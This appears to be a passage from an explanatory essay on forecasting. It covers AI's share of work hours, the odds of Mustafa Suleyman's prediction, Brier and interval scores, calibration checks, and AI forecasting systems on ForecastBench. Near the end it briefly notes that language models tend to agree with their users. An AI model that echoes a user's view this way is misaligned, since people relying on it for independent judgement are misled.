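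Some recent changes support a higher figure. Agents have improved a great deal since the spring, and employers are buying more AI. Gallup reported a six-point jump in organisational adoption in 2026 and has found that managers' support is closely linked to whether their staff use AI. Unattended agents are a reason for a lower figure. A median of 7.5% reflects slightly more weight on the reasons for growth.

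The 80% interval runs from 5.3% to 10.5%. The lower end is the August 2026 share, so the forecast gives a one-in-ten chance that the share will be no higher than it was then. To reach the upper end, the share would have to rise from its May level at nearly twice its earlier pace. A small group of workers could cause such a rise. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all hours saved. If another 5% of workers began using AI for half their hours, the national share would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

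LEAP's median of 8% falls inside the interval. Todd's forecast of 12% falls outside it, though he made it before the August reading. Bettors on Manifold give a 14% chance to a share below 5%, 38% to a share between 5% and 10%, and nearly all of the rest to a share above 10%. The forecast here gives a share above 10% only about a 13% chance. Although the bettors are few and use play money, a gap that large is a good reason to check the sums again and write down why the forecast differs. It differs here because the share would have to rise almost four points in 18 months from its highest recorded level to pass 10%.

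### The strict version of Suleyman's claim

Under the strict reading of Mustafa Suleyman's prediction, AI must do more than half the computer work in the four occupations he named by 12 August 2027, with only spot checks. AI's share is measured by the hours the work would take without AI.

National figures give a starting point. In August 2026, people used AI in 5.3% of their hours and said it saved them another 2.1%. Without AI, the work they did with it would have taken 7.4 of every 102.1 hours, or about 7%. The four occupations use AI more than most. If they used it three times as much as the average worker, the figure would be 22%, but that would include everything from a polished email to a finished contract.

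The earlier technologies give a rough base rate. The records for motors, electric light, PCs, the internet and generative AI together cover more than 100 years of adoption, and use never went from under a tenth to over half in a single year. The rule of succession, a formula for events that have not happened yet, estimates the chance in the next trial as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without the event. Counting each year as a trial, 100 years gives a chance of about 1%. The years are not independent, and AI may differ from all of these technologies, so the figure is only a starting point.

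Breaking the claim into parts gives a similar answer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI will be good enough by the spring. If it is, there might be a 5% chance that employers hand over most of this work by August, and if they do, a 25% chance that people stop checking every item. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. This estimate can be too low because it leaves out ways the claim could come true that nobody thought of. A final probability of 1% allows for that, and for judges who read the evidence generously.

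Claims about a whole economy deserve a low starting probability because many organisations must change at once. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters switched to agents within months, but one organisation's speed is weak evidence of the average across thousands, most of which started later and have less help. Even people in the AI industry expect national change to be gradual. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and the economy, the median employee of an AI company expected growth of 2.5% a year, the same as the median economist and the median member of the public.

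New evidence could raise the 1% quickly. Suppose a survey in March 2027 finds that accountants already leave a fifth of their work to agents with only spot checks. If that finding is 20 times as likely if Suleyman is about to be right as if he is wrong, the odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, and the probability rises to 17%. Insurers agreeing to cover unreviewed AI work would also be strong evidence. Competition might speed up adoption too, as one contributor to Metaculus' forecasting hub suggests, because heavy users of AI could force their rivals to adjust. Another model that beats lawyers on a test should move the probability much less, since the 40% for capability is already the largest number in the chain.

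### The Brier score

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.9², or 0.81, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Squaring is what makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score to expect is

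*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.30 by saying 0%, and 0.57 by saying 90%. If the error weren't squared, the same forecaster's expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so they would do best by saying 0%.

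The forecast above gives a 13% chance that the share of hours will exceed 10%, while Manifold's prices imply about 48%. They score 0.02 and 0.23 respectively if the share stays below 10%, and 0.76 and 0.27 if it goes above. The worse forecaster could easily score better on a single question, so scores mean little until there are dozens of them, preferably on the same questions.

The score also barely changes between one very small probability and another. If the strict version of Suleyman's claim fails, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, although the second probability is five times the first. A logarithmic score is better for a firm whose plans depend on rare events, because it penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily.

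### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the result less than 80% of the time is overconfident. Anyone with a list of the forecaster's past intervals can check this by counting how many contained the result.

On Todd's five AI questions, three results fell within his intervals and two were far above them. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly 26% of the time, so five questions are too few to show that his intervals were too narrow. With the same hit rate over 20 questions (12 hits and 8 misses), the chance would be only 3%. Both misses were underestimates, which is a reason to raise the forecasts as well as widen the intervals.

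Most people make too few forecasts about AI to learn much from them, but they can practise on ordinary ones. The wholesaler's accountant could write an 80% interval each month for the hours that the reconciliation will take. After a year, nine or ten of the twelve intervals should contain the actual time. If only 60% did over a longer run, and her errors were roughly bell-shaped, she would need to make her intervals about 50% wider.

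Counting only how often intervals contain the result would reward a forecaster for making every interval very wide. The interval score, where lower is better, also penalizes width. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside. An interval from 5.3% to 10.5% scores 5.2 if it contains the result. A narrower interval from 7% to 8% scores 1 if it contains the result, but 16 if the share turns out to be 5.5%.

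The median should be compared with a simple baseline, such as no change since August. If the share in November 2027 is 6%, the median forecast of 7.5% will have missed by 1.5 points and the baseline by 0.7. The adjustments would then have made the forecast worse, and the forecaster should check which one caused the larger error.

### Forecasts from AI systems

AI systems can now carry out much of this procedure. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes one such system. Its agents search news sources and make several forecasts of the same event, a supervising agent reconciles these forecasts, and a statistical correction offsets the biases of language models.

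ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series, including economic statistics and share prices, and others from prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. An earlier extrapolation, in the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity therefore came about four months early, well within the interval.

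The superforecasters last answered questions for the test in 2024, and the Institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares the AI systems with human performance from one point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the Institute accepts that the estimate grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also pointed to the superforecasters' lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8, but by July Cassi's system had overtaken them.

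On the market questions, forecasters see the market's current price before they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the site in August 2026. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no skill would pass a 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can therefore match skilled people on these questions partly by staying near a price that other people have set.

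Tests on past events have a different weakness, because the system's search may find articles written after the answer was known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions already settled. Leaked information affected an estimated 1.65% of its search results. The same system's test on live questions covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus. The review concludes that nobody had yet tested the claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leakage or chance.

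People who compete against these systems nevertheless take them seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July 2026 that the best systems were about six months from matching top professionals, and quoted some superforecasters who were no longer confident of winning. Bots and professionals tied in a contest that summer, which suggests six months was, if anything, too long.

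A system's accuracy on ForecastBench is good evidence of how well it will forecast similar questions. The series for the share of work hours is on FRED, one of the databases the test draws on, but it has to be forecast almost a year ahead from a few quarterly readings. Early rankings rest on short-range questions, because a system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts. Questions about a single firm are even less like those tested. For example, there is no market price to start from and no news to search when forecasting whether an agent will cut a wholesaler's bookkeeping costs by a fifth.

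A forecaster can still get a lot from such a system. The forecaster should give it the readings, their dates and the exact question, and get its answer before showing it their own number, since language models tend to agree with their users. If its answer differs from the forecaster's by several points, its reasons are worth reading. A firm that wants to rely on such a system could first spend a year scoring its monthly forecasts of the firm's own figures.

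### What to check in mid-2027

Three more quarterly readings, for November 2026 and February and May 2027, should be available by the summer of 2027. If the forecast is on track, the share of hours in May will be about 7%. The thresholds in the table are judgements, and writing them down now makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

| Indicator | Latest value | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
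|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 5.3%, August 2026 | Above 8% in May 2027 | Below 6% |
| Work hours saved | 2.1%, August 2026 | Above 3% | Below 2% |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 40.5%, August 2026 | Above 50% | Below 40% |
| Employees using AI at least weekly (Chalfant) | 28%, October 2026 | Above 38% | Below 28% |
| Firms using AI (BTOS) | 25.0%, November 2026 | Above 32% | Below 26% |

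The first row should get the most weight, because its series determines how the question resolves. A reading of 8.5% in May would justify a median of about 9%, and one of 5.5% would justify about 6%. The series for hours saved moves slowly. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports a rise from 1.6% to 2.2% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, so a figure above 3% would be a clear acceleration.

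The first three rows come from the same people answering the same survey, so an unusual sample would move all three, as may have happened in August. If they rise together, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The Gallup and Census figures are more useful as a check because they come from different respondents.

Impressive new models can also lead forecasters to overestimate how quickly use will rise. A release in April 2027 may justify a large change to a benchmark forecast that same day, but it can add to hours of use only after people get access and find something to do with it. Few people will have done both by the May survey.

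Forecasters also tend to forget that time passing without the event is evidence against it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that an event will happen within a year, and thinks it equally likely to come at any point. If it hasn't happened after six months, the chance for the remaining six is 1 − √0.8, or about 11%. Someone who left the forecast at 20% would be assuming, for no reason, that the event had become almost twice as likely per month. The 1% for Suleyman's claim should shrink in the same way as August approaches, unless new evidence supports the claim. Each revision needs its own date and score, and the December forecast stays on the record beside it.
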